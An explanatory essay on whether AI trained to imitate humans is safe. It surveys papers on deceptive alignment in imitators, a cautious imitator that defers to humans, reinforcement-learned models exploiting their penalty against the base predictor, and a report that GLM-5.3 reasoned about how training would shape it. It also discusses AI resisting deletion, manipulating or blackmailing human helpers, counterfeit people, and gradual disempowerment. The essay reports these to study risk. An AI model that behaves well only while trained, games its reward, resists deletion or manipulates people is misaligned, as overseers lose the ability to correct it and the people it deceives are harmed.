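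The same parameters might handle both prediction and plotting. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network trained to name the subject of a picture and the artist behind a piece of audio. If the developers stop giving it audio, it will slowly lose its ability to identify artists, because every new adjustment is made to improve its performance on pictures. An ability to plot that never improves a prediction should fade in the same way.

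They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on how engineers build the network. It may also overlook idle agents. Training corrects a part of the network only as far as that part affects the output, so an agent whose approval never changed anything might get almost no correction and survive. Many training recipes shrink parameters that contribute nothing, which would help, and it's hard to see why training would build an idle agent in the first place. Deceptive alignment therefore seems possible in a pure imitator, but there is little reason to expect it.

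### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Everything so far concerns a machine that already imitates well. A machine that is still learning will make mistakes, and one mistake can put it in a situation that no human in its data ever faced. Earlier proofs about imitation learning avoided this problem by assuming the learner could start again, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops that assumption and presents an imitator that asks a human for help.

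The imitator has several models of the human, each of which assigns a probability to every action the human might take next. It weights each model by how well that model has predicted the human so far, and uses only those with higher weights. It then gives each possible action the *lowest* probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator leaves the choice to the human.

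Suppose that there are two serious models and two possible actions.

| | Action A | Action B | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| The imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The imitator does A 50% of the time, does B 30% of the time, and asks the other 20% of the time. It asks more often the more the models disagree, and never asks when they agree completely.

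The caution matters most for actions that the human would never take. If model 2 also gave a 10% probability to wiring all the firm's money abroad, while model 1, the correct one, gave it a probability of zero, an imitator that averaged the two models with equal weight would wire the money 5% of the time. The cautious imitator uses the lower probability, zero, so it never wires the money on its own.

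Each time the human answers, the imitator multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model had given to the human's choice. In the two-action example, if the human picks A, the ratio of model 1's weight to model 2's is multiplied by 7/5. The imitator drops a model once its share of the total weight falls below a threshold, α. If the human behaves like model 1, the two models start with equal weight and α is 1%, the imitator needs about 56 answers to drop model 2, and after that it works without the human.

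Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a made-up travel agency with three clients, who want restaurant recommendations in certain proportions and quit if the proportions are clearly wrong. The imitator began with about half a million models of the employee who makes the recommendations. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for her help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client wants a recommendation in roughly three steps out of eight, so she handled about 4% of the requests.

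The theorems cover much more general cases. If *w* is the weight that the true model of the human starts with, the true model stays among the serious ones forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/*w*. The imitator asks less and less often, in the sense that if you cube its probability of asking at each step and add up the results, the expected total is at most

(number of actions) × (24/*w* + 12) / α³.

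The result that matters for safety is that if a bad event would have been extremely unlikely with the human in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. There is a formula for how unlikely it is.

These guarantees are very loose. In the two-action example, the formula for asking puts the limit on the total at 120 million, when the actual total would be about 2. The formula for bad events is worse. With the same numbers, it gives no useful limit for even the first step unless the human's chance of causing the event was well under one in 10^100. The imitator itself does far better. As long as the true model is among the serious ones, the imitator acting alone gives an action no more than the human's own probability, and asking adds no more than that again. So in any single step it can at most double the human's chance of doing something terrible. But small excesses can multiply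 over a long run, which makes it very important that the questions become rare.

The theorems also assume that the imitator's collection includes the true model of the human, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many real settings. Somebody has to set α well below *w* without knowing *w*. The result on bad events also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whether the human or the machine chose it. Finally, the human's behaviour has to be safe to copy.

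### Unable or unwilling?

The weakest point in Cohen and Hutter's main argument is probably its opening premise. When Grilo (2024) shared the manuscript in a forum post also titled *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, the commenter Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has ever taken control of humanity because nobody has ever been able to. We can't infer from this what people would do if they could, and an imitator with far greater abilities would be able to take control.

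Vasco Grilo replied that most people don't want that much power, and that someone who receives $10 million will usually invest it sensibly rather than take wild risks to turn it into $10 trillion. Barnett accepted that wealth matters less to people as they get more of it, but he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent, supposing they could get and keep it. Barnett is more convincing, because many rulers in history stopped expanding only when somebody stopped them.

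Barnett nevertheless agrees that imitators are probably safe, but he thinks this is because they won't have godlike powers. He doubts that we can safely rely on their weakness in the long run.

His objection doesn't affect the other premise, that even a person with absolute power would very rarely want everyone dead, if only because, as Grilo points out, nobody would be left to admire them. So Cohen and Hutter still have a decent argument that a good imitator wouldn't cause extinction. But humanity could also permanently lose control of its future to a ruler who kept everyone alive. Plenty of humans would make that sort of ruler, and a machine that did the same could still be imitating them well.

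"Very few" people still includes some, and Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, called the argument extremely naive because some extremists do want mass death and someone could train a machine to imitate them. Grilo answered that such groups couldn't afford to train a leading model, given that Google's Gemini had cost $630 million. But they wouldn't have to train one, because a language model has already learned to imitate all sorts of people and can be prompted to adopt a persona for free.

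### Many people at once

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) are much more concerned about imitation. The lead author is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Michael Cohen is an author of both papers, so they presumably contradict each other less than they seem to.

A machine trained to imitate humans could still become more capable than a human. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers train a language model on nearly everything people have written, so it can draw on medicine, law and programming in a single plan, which no individual could. Developers then give it tools, including search programs that examine possibilities much faster than people can. It can also run as millions of copies that exchange information far faster than people can talk. Even at human speed, a million copies working for one day put in more than 2,700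 years of labour.

This is hard to reconcile with the answer to Branwen's story. A human author doesn't know how to take over the world, but a million tireless copies of that author with access to every textbook might get further. Even if each copy imitated a person perfectly, together they could do something no person has ever done.

*Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* describes how the same advantages could help with safety. If you had a faithful simulation of a trustworthy human, you could run it faster as computers improved and get a superhuman safety researcher whom you had reason to trust. Whether the extra speed is helpful or dangerous depends on whom the machine imitates. The post leaves open how the simulation could safely improve itself.

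Bengio and colleagues expect a model that learns from human text to pick up malice and deceit, as well as ordinary human goals such as staying alive. Some of the characters that a prompt could lead it to imitate would, in the machine's position, want more freedom and lie to get it. Cohen and Hutter ask what a human would do with total control over humanity. Their reasoning supports the opposite conclusion if we ask instead what a human would do on learning that they were a program and that their owners planned to delete them. Many people would resist, so a good imitation of them would resist too.

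Imitators also learn what people would say, which is often untrue. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains "AI will never surpass humans". The model learns that somebody might write this, whether or not it is true. So even a perfect imitator couldn't be relied on to warn people about its own dangers.

The danger that Bengio and colleagues describe can arise even if a machine imitates humans perfectly, because it might imitate the wrong person, or a decent person while having powers that no human has had. None of this is a reason to believe in a hidden agent that waits for training to end. If a machine purely imitates mostly ordinary people, human extinction still looks unlikely. A lasting loss of control looks more likely than extinction, especially if someone runs a great many copies with few restrictions.

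### Models that do more than imitate

However, almost nobody uses a pure imitator, because companies train a model to predict text and then train it further, often with reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter write that the small risk from imitators "stands in stark contrast" to the risk from reinforcement learning agents and other systems that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. They want governments to restrict these long-term planning systems.

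Bengio and colleagues compare a system that maximises its score to a bear trained with fish. A cub will do tricks for fish, but once it has grown into a grizzly and noticed its strength, it can simply take them. A capable enough system might likewise find that it can score higher by controlling the scoring than by doing its task, and that it then has to stop people from interfering.

Today's models are somewhere between the two. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, describe the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners that are rewarded for high scores but penalised for straying from the original text predictor. If the predictor imitates decent people well, you might expect the penalty to keep the model decent too.

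The penalty constrains the model less than it seems to. It is large when the model often does something to which the predictor gives a very low probability. Suppose that in some new situation a decent human would *never* do X. If the penalty were measured against the real human, it would be infinite for a model that did X. But the predictor has no data on humans in this situation, so it might give X a probability of one in a thousand. Measured against the predictor, the penalty for always doing X is only about 10 bits, because log₂ 1,000 is roughly 10. If X earns a very high score, that score can outweigh the penalty.

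Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised predictor. A model could imitate humans until something simple happens for the first time, then switch to nearly the highest-scoring behaviour possible. The penalty for switching would depend on how briefly the event and the goal can be described, not on how well the original humans behaved. More data barely helps, since new things keep happening. Makers of self-driving cars face this problem because even enormous datasets don't cover everything that happens on a road.

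They also trained a language model, Mixtral, in this way, and found that it did exploit the predictor's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that current systems are too weak to fail in quite the way the theory describes.

The proposed remedy is to penalize the model for departing from the cautious imitator instead. In the example with the firm's money, the cautious imitator gave the transfer a probability of zero, so even a very high score couldn't make up for the penalty. Nobody can yet run the cautious imitator at that scale, or test a good approximation of it.

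A finding from October 2026 shows how far a model trained with reinforcement learning can get from the simple predictor that Cohen and Hutter defend. Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, were reading transcripts of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning occasionally took into account that its present actions might become training material and so shape later models. In some cases it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training could make similar misbehaviour more likely. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the tests didn't mention training.

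In the reported examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, which is much better than plotting. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over, as in deceptive alignment. GLM-5.3 evidently can reason from beliefs about how training might change it, although Cohen and Hutter thought an agent inside an imitator would have no reason to form such beliefs.

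It is far from a pure imitator, though. According to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), it has the same base model as its predecessor, and the company credits the improvements to later training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this training included reinforcement learning on tasks in many simulated workspaces. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed as the model tried to work out what would earn a high score during reinforcement learning. If they are right, the finding supports Cohen and Hutter's warning about such training but is little evidence about machines that only imitate.

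The model may instead have picked up the idea from human writing, since people have published a great deal about AI systems that behave well only during training. Researchers could look for the same reasoning in the base model, before any reinforcement learning. If they found it there, even pure imitators could form the beliefs that Cohen and Hutter thought such systems had no reason to form.

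## How machines that pose as people could harm humanity

Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe doesn't rule out a machine that imitates a swindler. One argument that such machines could endanger the whole species is that people will stop trusting each other once any stranger could be a machine. Another is that a machine could get people to do physical work that it can't do itself. The most developed argument is that machines could do people's jobs so well that nobody needs those people, and it would hold even if every machine were labeled as a machine.

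### Counterfeit people

In May 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett published an essay in *The Atlantic* about AI systems that pass themselves off as human. He called them counterfeit people and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", in a passage that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reprints. He wanted governments to outlaw them.

Dennett compared machines that pose as people to counterfeit money. Whoever is left holding a forged banknote loses money, but if enough forgeries circulate, shopkeepers start refusing real notes too. He wrote that many societies executed forgers because forgery undermines the trust that society depends on.

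Dennett argued that we tend to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person. He had long called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by supposing that it has beliefs and desires. Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, quotes him as saying that the habit is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". In his view, whoever owns many counterfeit people can therefore hold our attention and exploit our fears. The counterfeits talk us into policies and beliefs that make us easier to manipulate later, or we get tired of checking who is real and stop paying attention. Either way, voters stop giving informed consent to their government, and Dennett thought democracy depended on that consent. He added that counterfeit people are weapons that, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce, so we might lose control of them.

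Dennett thought the damage to trust would be enormous even if people learned to spot the counterfeits. This part of his argument requires machines that can fool people, but no particular person has to be fooled. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Trust between strangers could fail in much the same way if people who had only heard about fake strangers stopped answering real ones.

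Several readers at Daily Nous thought Dennett could not consistently call such machines "counterfeit people", because he had argued for decades that a system has beliefs if it is useful enough to treat it as having them. Another reader answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, and that pain and consciousness matter too. That reply seems right, but the dispute hardly affects Dennett's warning, since a machine that phones you and says it is your grandson has deceived you whether or not it has beliefs.

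A more damaging objection is that most of these harms don't need a convincing fake person. A commenter on Schliesser's post pointed out that human fraudsters already court lonely people on dating apps and human broadcasters already lie about politics, and couldn't see what AI added except slightly more efficient fraud. The gain in efficiency is probably more than slight, since one program can court a million people at once. But a video feed can capture people's attention without posing as anybody, and an openly artificial chatbot can still flatter its users into bad decisions. Of these harms, only the loss of trust in strangers depends on machines that pass for human.

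Schliesser, who commented on a draft of the essay, doubts the comparison with money. He thinks forgery mainly hurt the ruler, who collected taxes and paid salaries in the currency and so needed to control it. When gold and silver were scarce, forged coins could help trade. Countries abolished the death penalty for forgery as power passed from kings to parliaments, and Schliesser suspects they had noticed that a large, varied society could cope with some forgeries.

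One of Dennett's commenters, Tim Worstall, distinguished two kinds of forgery. Some forgers used cheaper metal, which destroyed confidence in coins. Others used the proper metal but bypassed the royal mint, which only cost the king his cut. Counterfeit people mostly resemble the coins made of cheaper metal, because someone who befriends a counterfeit person gets less than they expected. So Dennett's comparison holds, though the history suggests that a society can tolerate many bad coins before it collapses.

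Schliesser also points out that much of life still happens in person. Politicians have to turn up to vote and couples to marry, and we already use passwords, identity cards and passport checks against impostors. Another commenter imagined someone arranging to meet a counterfeit person from a dating site. The deception ends when the counterfeit doesn't show up. But somebody replied that school boards met on Zoom during the COVID-19 pandemic. Checking people in person works well except in an emergency that keeps everyone at home.

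Schliesser worries more about overreaction. Fear of fake people could by itself lead a government to build a surveillance system to check that everyone online is real, and such a system would be hard to dismantle. Anonymous critics of the government would be among the first to suffer.

### Losing trust before a disaster

Dennett told The Spectator that losing the capacity for trust "could be the end of civilisation". Schliesser notes that human extinction is more frightening than the end of a civilisation and so gets more attention, although he finds it much more far-fetched. A collapse of trust would, on its own, endanger institutions but not the species. People have survived the fall of civilisations before. If nobody could trust a message from a stranger, banks, courts and elections would be in serious trouble, but people could still grow food and deal with neighbours they recognised.

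Machines that pose as people might still make some other disaster worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a risk in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until one critical event becomes a catastrophe. Jedlička summarises a scenario of this kind from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation by AI systems, attacks on computer networks, surveillance, lost trust and economic trouble build up together until society collapses.

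Suppose that a dangerous new disease appears and 20 doctors in different towns email the health ministry about it, but machines have also sent the ministry 1,980 equally convincing emails from doctors who don't exist. If each email takes 15 minutes to check, finding the 20 real reports takes 500 hours, or a full working day for about 60 people. Later, the ministry has to persuade millions of people that its own instructions are real. Days matter in an epidemic, so the fake emails could lead to many deaths even if no official believed them.

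The ministry would presumably learn from this and next time telephone hospitals it already knew. Jedlička mainly criticizes Kasirzadeh's scenario for leaving out such reactions. The scenario's feedback loops all make matters worse, and people hardly fight back. This criticism is fair, although people can only correct a mistake if they survive it. A loss of trust could raise the death toll of a pandemic or make a war harder to stop, but it would endanger the species only if the pandemic or war could already threaten everyone.

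### Getting people to act as its hands

A machine that exists only as software can't act physically, but it can ask people to act for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of where this might lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists social manipulation among six abilities that could bring a machine to power. A machine with superhuman social skills could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into connecting it to the outside world, and persuade governments to do what suited it.

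The book also describes a scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky's in which the human helpers would need to know very little. A machine works out how to build tiny devices from proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order and ship it in vials. Then it finds one person it can pay, blackmail or trick into mixing the contents. The mixture forms a simple device that builds a better one, and after that the machine no longer needs human help.

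Passing for a human would help a machine recruit human helpers. A technician who thinks she is working for a small biotechnology firm will ask fewer questions than one who knows that her employer is a program. But a machine could also recruit people without deceiving them about what it is. Some would mix the vials for a good fee even if they knew a machine was paying, and blackmail works just as well when the victim knows that the blackmailer is a machine. Others might knowingly help out of conviction or self-interest, like the "AI-loyalist" bloc that Jedlička imagines, whose members defend AI systems politically because their jobs and money depend on them.

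The usual objection is that Bostrom assumes a machine has superhuman skill at manipulation and then works out what it could do with that skill. The objection was stronger in 2014, when the best program in a Turing test couldn't clearly answer a question about its weight. Language models can now manage the conversation, but directing a group of strangers for months without arousing suspicion is very different from chatting for 15 minutes. In Yudkowsky's story, the difficult part is designing the proteins. Ordinary criminals could hire a technician, so a machine's ability to pass as human is little evidence that it could carry out the plan.

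Large plans are also hard to hide. If each helper independently has a 1% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it, a plan with ten helpers has about a 10% chance of exposure. With 100 helpers the chance is about 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. A machine would be less likely to be caught if it split the work into a few innocent-looking errands, as smugglers do. The risk would also be lower if trust had already collapsed, because the police might mistake a genuine warning for another fake.

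A machine that needs people's help is in some ways in the position of a dictator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and that they can question or refuse orders. If a machine killed everyone while it still relied on people to run the power stations, it would soon lose its electricity. So recruitment could lead to extinction only if the helpers first made themselves unnecessary, for example by building robots or the devices in Yudkowsky's story. Otherwise, a machine with many helpers could still take lasting control of people's affairs while keeping people alive to work for it.

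### The Turing Trap

Machines may make people unnecessary simply because companies find them cheaper. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) thinks that Turing's test helped lead researchers toward this outcome by making the imitation of humans their goal. The New York Times' *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Us or Empower Us* (2025) reports that he was still warning economists about it and still wanted machines that help people instead.

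Brynjolfsson distinguishes automation, where a machine does what a worker already does, from augmentation, where a machine lets the worker do something new. An employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers, and demand for flights rose so much that airlines hired more pilots. Brynjolfsson credits augmentation with most of the progress of the past two centuries, during which the median hourly wage has grown more than tenfold.

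He also thinks imitation is the less ambitious goal. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and free clay pots, but no modern medicine. Yet businesses like automation because it cuts costs, and tax law encourages it. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

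The Turing Trap takes bargaining power away from workers. A skilled worker's knowledge is in her head, so her employer has to keep her reasonably content. Once the knowledge is in software, the company owns it and can copy it, and she has much less to bargain with. Society could still share out the new wealth, but people who lived on their share could not stop the owners from cutting it. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade, where economists had proposed that the winners should compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and went back on the deal. In the Turing Trap, the owners' wealth also buys political power, which leaves everyone else unable to improve their position.

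None of this requires a machine to fool anybody. Payroll software can replace a payroll clerk even if it can't hold a conversation. Gonçalves objects to naming the trap after Turing, because nineteenth-century knitting frames were already imitating handmade cloth and putting craftsmen out of work. He also finds Brynjolfsson's distinction between augmenting workers and replacing them vague. A knitting frame "augmented" one worker while several others lost their livelihoods, and it isn't clear whether the machines in an Amazon warehouse augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. He would rather blame an economic system that lets a few people keep the gains.

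*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) makes a more optimistic objection, that automating one person's skill can create work for many others. London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Phones with digital maps made that skill nearly worthless, and the drivers' earnings fell. Yet millions of people who could drive but not navigate could now do the job.

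Here is an example of Agrawal and colleagues' model of this, with made-up numbers. Suppose that one million trained drivers each earn $100 a day, and two million other people each earn $60 a day in other jobs. An AI system then takes over the navigation, so all three million people can now do the job. Each person's driving is worth $84 a day after the cost of the system, and competition between firms for drivers brings pay to that amount. The trained drivers each lose $16 a day, and the others each gain $24. Total pay rises from $220 million to $252 million a day, and inequality falls.

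However, the model needs a second task that only people can do. If the car also drives itself, the system needs none of the three million. So Agrawal and colleagues have a good answer to Brynjolfsson while AI does only part of each job, but the answer gets weaker as AI does more. Even then, the Turing Trap would not endanger the species. Most people would lose power to other people, and the owners would have no particular reason to want anybody dead.

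### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues take the argument further and argue that even the owners may lose control. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without people.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. By one estimate, about 60% of national output has long gone to pay for labour, though Brynjolfsson cites research suggesting that this share has been falling. Companies sell us coffee because we have money, and most of us have money because companies need our work. Governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Even destructive ideologies used to be limited by their need for living believers to spread them.

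If machines can do all this work better, that dependence ends. A company that insists on human managers will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human generals may lose a war. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens think. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil state, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore everybody else. In their account, this could happen even if every system does just what its buyer asked for and none seeks power or deceives anyone.

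One institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If the state taxed the machines and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend entirely on the state when it no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from AI would also spend some of the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably in a growing economy but have no say in its direction. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop producing goods that only humans want, because humans have so little of the money. People could starve in an enormously rich economy, and could eventually die out. The earlier steps are much more plausible than the last ones.

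Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help a few people seize power, isn't convinced that all humans would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the machines' human owners. If AI systems earned wages too, competition from cheap copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax what was left. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the big AI companies would lose power, provided that their machines were honest and obedient. They are few, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they would have excellent advisers to warn them of what was coming. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-behaved machines is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power in a few people, or a catastrophe caused by machines with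 bad goals.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replies that even a perfectly loyal AI adviser for every person might not be enough. For example, if several small countries in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a peace. Or they might try to outdo each other with threats they couldn't take back, while the weaker countries refused any complicated deal for fear of a trick. The co-author acknowledges the uncertainty and says the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

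Davidson has the stronger argument about extinction, since rich and well-advised people would go to great lengths to avoid starving. He is less reassuring about control, since permanent rule by a few dozen people would also mean that humanity had lost control of its future. He also admits that he can construct a more convincing version, in which companies sell people AI systems that flatter them and play down the long-term risks. Customers prefer these to truthful ones, and gradually come to think it is fine for machines to use an ever larger share of the world's resources for their own purposes.

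Human-like conversation does matter in that story, even when nobody is deceived about what the machine is. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most people can't get unlimited affection and patience from other humans, but an AI companion can supply as much as they like. Somebody who falls in love with a chatbot usually knows it is a chatbot. People may be more willing to hand over decisions, money or legal rights to a machine that seems like a friend, and labelling it as a machine wouldn't necessarily stop them.

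Jedlička's objection to assuming that people are passive applies here too. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different approaches, which would make a worldwide and permanent loss of control less likely.

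But the machine-breakers lost, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to detect and stop unrest before it spreads. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and many revolutions have succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on the crowd. Workers and soldiers would have less of this power as machines took over the work and the policing, so resistance would be much more likely to succeed if it came early, before most people had lost anything.

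## Experiments on whether people can tell machines from humans

The director who emails an accountant, the small biotechnology firm and the 1,980 doctors who don't exist all depend on people mistaking machines for humans. Jones and Bergen (2026) note in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that in earlier three-party tests, judges who could compare an older language model with a real person identified the model more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen's own experiments produced very different results.

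### Five minutes and fifteen

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human being judged. The judge had two chats open side by side, one with the human and one with a machine, and up to five minutes to decide which was which. The machine's replies arrived after a delay that grew with their length, so that it didn't seem to type impossibly fast.

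Two leading language models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each played in two versions. One version's prompt contained the rules of the game, some recent news and an instruction to convince the judge that it was human. The other's prompt also described a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. An older model, GPT-4o, played without a persona, and ELIZA again served as a check on the judges.

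Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it had a persona, and LLaMa in 56%. Without a persona, the rates were only 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa, compared with 23% for ELIZA and 21% for GPT-4o. Each machine fooled the students less often than it fooled the online participants.

| Machine | Wins against students | Wins against online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) |
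| LLaMa, persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| LLaMa, no persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |

(These counts work out at 35% for GPT-4.5 without a persona and 22% for GPT-4o, each a point away from the published overall rates.)

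In a third experiment, 205 online participants had 15 minutes per game and couldn't finish early. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%).

### How much of this could be luck

If judges couldn't tell the machine from the human at all, each verdict would be as good as a coin flip. A machine that played 100 games would win about 50 on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far luck usually moves the result, would be √(100 × ½ × ½), or 5 games.

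If the machine wins 73 of 100 games, it is 23 above the number expected by chance, or 4.6 standard deviations. Coin flips give 73 or more wins about once in 430,000 attempts, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. If the machine wins 56, it is only 1.2 standard deviations above, and coin flips do that well about one time in seven, so the result is weak evidence that judges find the machine more human than people.

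The real experiments were larger. GPT-4.5 with a persona won 185 of 254 games across the two groups, 58 more than expected by chance. If the judges had been guessing at random, the probability of it winning that many would be less than one in a trillion. A few gullible judges could not have produced the result either, because each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 only once.

LLaMa with a persona won 139 of 247 games. If each game were a coin flip, a result at least that lopsided would occur roughly one time in 20, which is about the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the results differed between groups, with LLaMa winning 65% of its games against online participants and 45% against students. If the two groups were equally easy to fool, a gap that large would occur in only about one in 400 studies.

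It is also doubtful whether LLaMa's 45% win rate against students should count as a pass. With only 108 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 55%, and at 36% the students would be right nearly two times in three. ELIZA's poor scores show that judges could spot a very bad imitator, but not that they could spot a fairly good one. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this problem, because judges reliably picked it as the human over real people.

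The 15-minute result for GPT-5 is weaker than the five-minute result for GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen put the chance of such a lopsided score at about 2%, or 5% after allowing for the number of tests they ran. The result is good evidence that judges couldn't pick out GPT-5 as the machine, but only modest evidence that they found it more human than the real people.

### Chips and guacamole

Judges rarely asked the sort of question Turing had imagined. Jones and Bergen found that judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of five-minute games. The judges made small talk in 61% of games, asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%, and asked whether the other party was human in 19%.

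Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. This is not very surprising, because people have written a lot about experiences such as being in love, and language models learn from that writing. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

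When people explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation, and some cited a gut feeling. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a player human was that the player didn't know something. Judges who chose the more ignorant player were often right, which is roughly the reverse of what you'd expect in a test of intelligence.

*Judging the Judges*, a related study by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, includes two verdicts in which these cues misled judges. In one, a judge who was completely certain that a real person was a machine explained, "Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving", and also found the replies too robotic. In the other, a judge was equally certain that GPT-4o was human because it used abbreviations like "hbu" and "prob", but the researchers had told it to write informally and make mistakes.

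Even ELIZA's wins came partly from judges' expectations. Some judges picked it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. So a player wins by fitting the judge's idea of a human or by not fitting the judge's idea of a machine. That explains how judges could pick GPT-4.5 over real people. The real people were just themselves, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

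Jones and Bergen also argue that simple tricks can't explain the wins, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person at least half the time. This is only partly convincing, because if judges go by slang and only the machine is told to use it, a simple trick could win many games. It would be interesting to repeat the experiment with both players given the persona prompt.

People who read the transcript of a Turing test are no better at telling machines from humans than the judges who ask the questions. Rathi and colleagues had 50 students each read 50 transcripts of two-party tests. The students were right 60% of the time and the original judges 64%, a difference that could easily be chance. The students judged GPT-4o with its informal persona to be human 84% of the time, more often than they judged actual humans to be human. This matters for social media, where far more people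 read an argument between strangers than join in.

### Captions, colours and eye movements

People also encounter machines' work without talking to them, for example when they read a caption or a review. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks and used them in 72,191 tests, with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most of these tests, a judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and had to say whether a human or a machine had produced it. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, an earlier version of the paper, gives these results for the human judges:

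| Task | Right about human answers | Right about machine answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a caption for a picture | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Giving the first word that comes to mind | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three things in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Moving the eyes over a picture | 63% | 50% | 57% |

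The judges would average 50% by guessing and 100% if they were never wrong. They were slightly better than chance at everything.

Judgments this unreliable are of little use in practice. Suppose one commenter in ten on a forum is a machine, and a reader judges conversations as well as the people in the table. She would accept 66% of the humans as human, but also 53% of the machines. If she decides that a commenter is human, the chance that it's a machine falls only from 10% to about 8%. If she decides that it's a machine, the chance rises only to about 13%.

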